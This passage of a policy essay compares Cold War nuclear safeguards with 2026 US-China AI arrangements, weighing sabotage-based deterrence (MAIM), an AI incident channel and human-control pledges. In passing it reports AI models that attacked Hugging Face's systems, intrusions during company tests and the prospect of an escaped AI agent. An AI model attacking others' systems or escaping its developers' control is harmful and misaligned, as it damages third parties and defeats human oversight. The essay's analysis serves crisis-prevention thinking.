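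Cold War governments behaved in much this way. While Kennedy was trying to avoid a nuclear war, the United States was running a covert campaign to overthrow Castro, a risk it could take because the operations were small and deniable. The campaign contributed to the fear of invasion that Khrushchev gave as his reason for sending the missiles, rather than making Moscow more cautious about Cuba.

The comparison of deaths also leaves out the risk of war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. If each mistaken attack had only a 1% chance of leading to war between them, the chance that at least one of the 18 in the example would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. A careful leader would take that danger into account, which would raise the threshold for sabotage. But leaders would have to estimate the danger, perhaps with no better information than Kennedy had about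 the Soviet submarines.

Defenders of MAIM therefore have to choose between sabotage mild enough that mistakes are tolerable and sabotage severe enough to frighten states as nuclear war frightened Khrushchev. States will probably use the mild kind often, while a mistake with the severe kind could be disastrous. Hendrycks and Khoja's more modest aim of gaining a few years fits mild sabotage better. Under that aim, sabotage will happen, and success depends on both sides keeping it limited through many rounds. The nuclear record contains no long exchange of direct attacks between the superpowers that could show whether rivals would show such restraint.

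### The safeguards so far

Besides relying on fear, nuclear rivals added locks, repairs and agreements after each scare, or sometimes before it. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on fewer AI safeguards, and these are much less definite.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like Kennedy's coded locks, the statement was meant to help leaders control their forces. But the locks work even if an officer disobeys, while the statement came without any device, inspection or shared procedure. It also covers only nuclear weapons, so it might stop an AI system from launching a missile but does not apply to an attack on a data centre.

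Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Officials from both countries discussed AI during trade negotiations that September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to SI and the Chinese one to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement contained few details.

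The channel is the closest equivalent to the hotline. Washington and Beijing did better than Kennedy and Khrushchev in agreeing on it before any crisis over AI, since the superpowers opened their line ten months after the Cuban crisis. In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models caused a serious incident. But the hotline agreement specified the equipment and how messages would travel, while EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

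The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had a similar weakness, since the side with the alarm decided whether it was serious enough to report. AI adds another weakness, because a government can warn its rival only about what its companies have told it. For ten days in July, Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it, and for about seven months Anthropic did not know about its own earliest case. A notice also has to reach the right people, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not. A warning about an escaped AI agent would have to travel from a company to its government, then to the other government, and finally to the engineers whose systems were under attack.

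Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "minimum guardrails" on AI but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but in a single interview he said both that it covered "any military decisions" and that it covered only major operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

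The difference between "any" and "major" matters for MAIM because a government could easily decide that spoiling a training run is not a major military operation. Even the broader wording would not have covered the intrusions of 2026, which companies caused during their own tests. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about American dominance.

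Washington and Beijing have announced nothing like the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which specified the manoeuvres captains had to avoid. A comparable agreement on AI might ban hacking of certain systems, or require companies to tell both governments before they test an AI's hacking skills with its safeguards removed, much as Washington and Moscow still notify each other of missile launches.

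Three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The nuclear risk reduction centres acquired that habit by sending routine messages. The AI dialogue was due to meet in November 2026, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had met. Trump and Xi were to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
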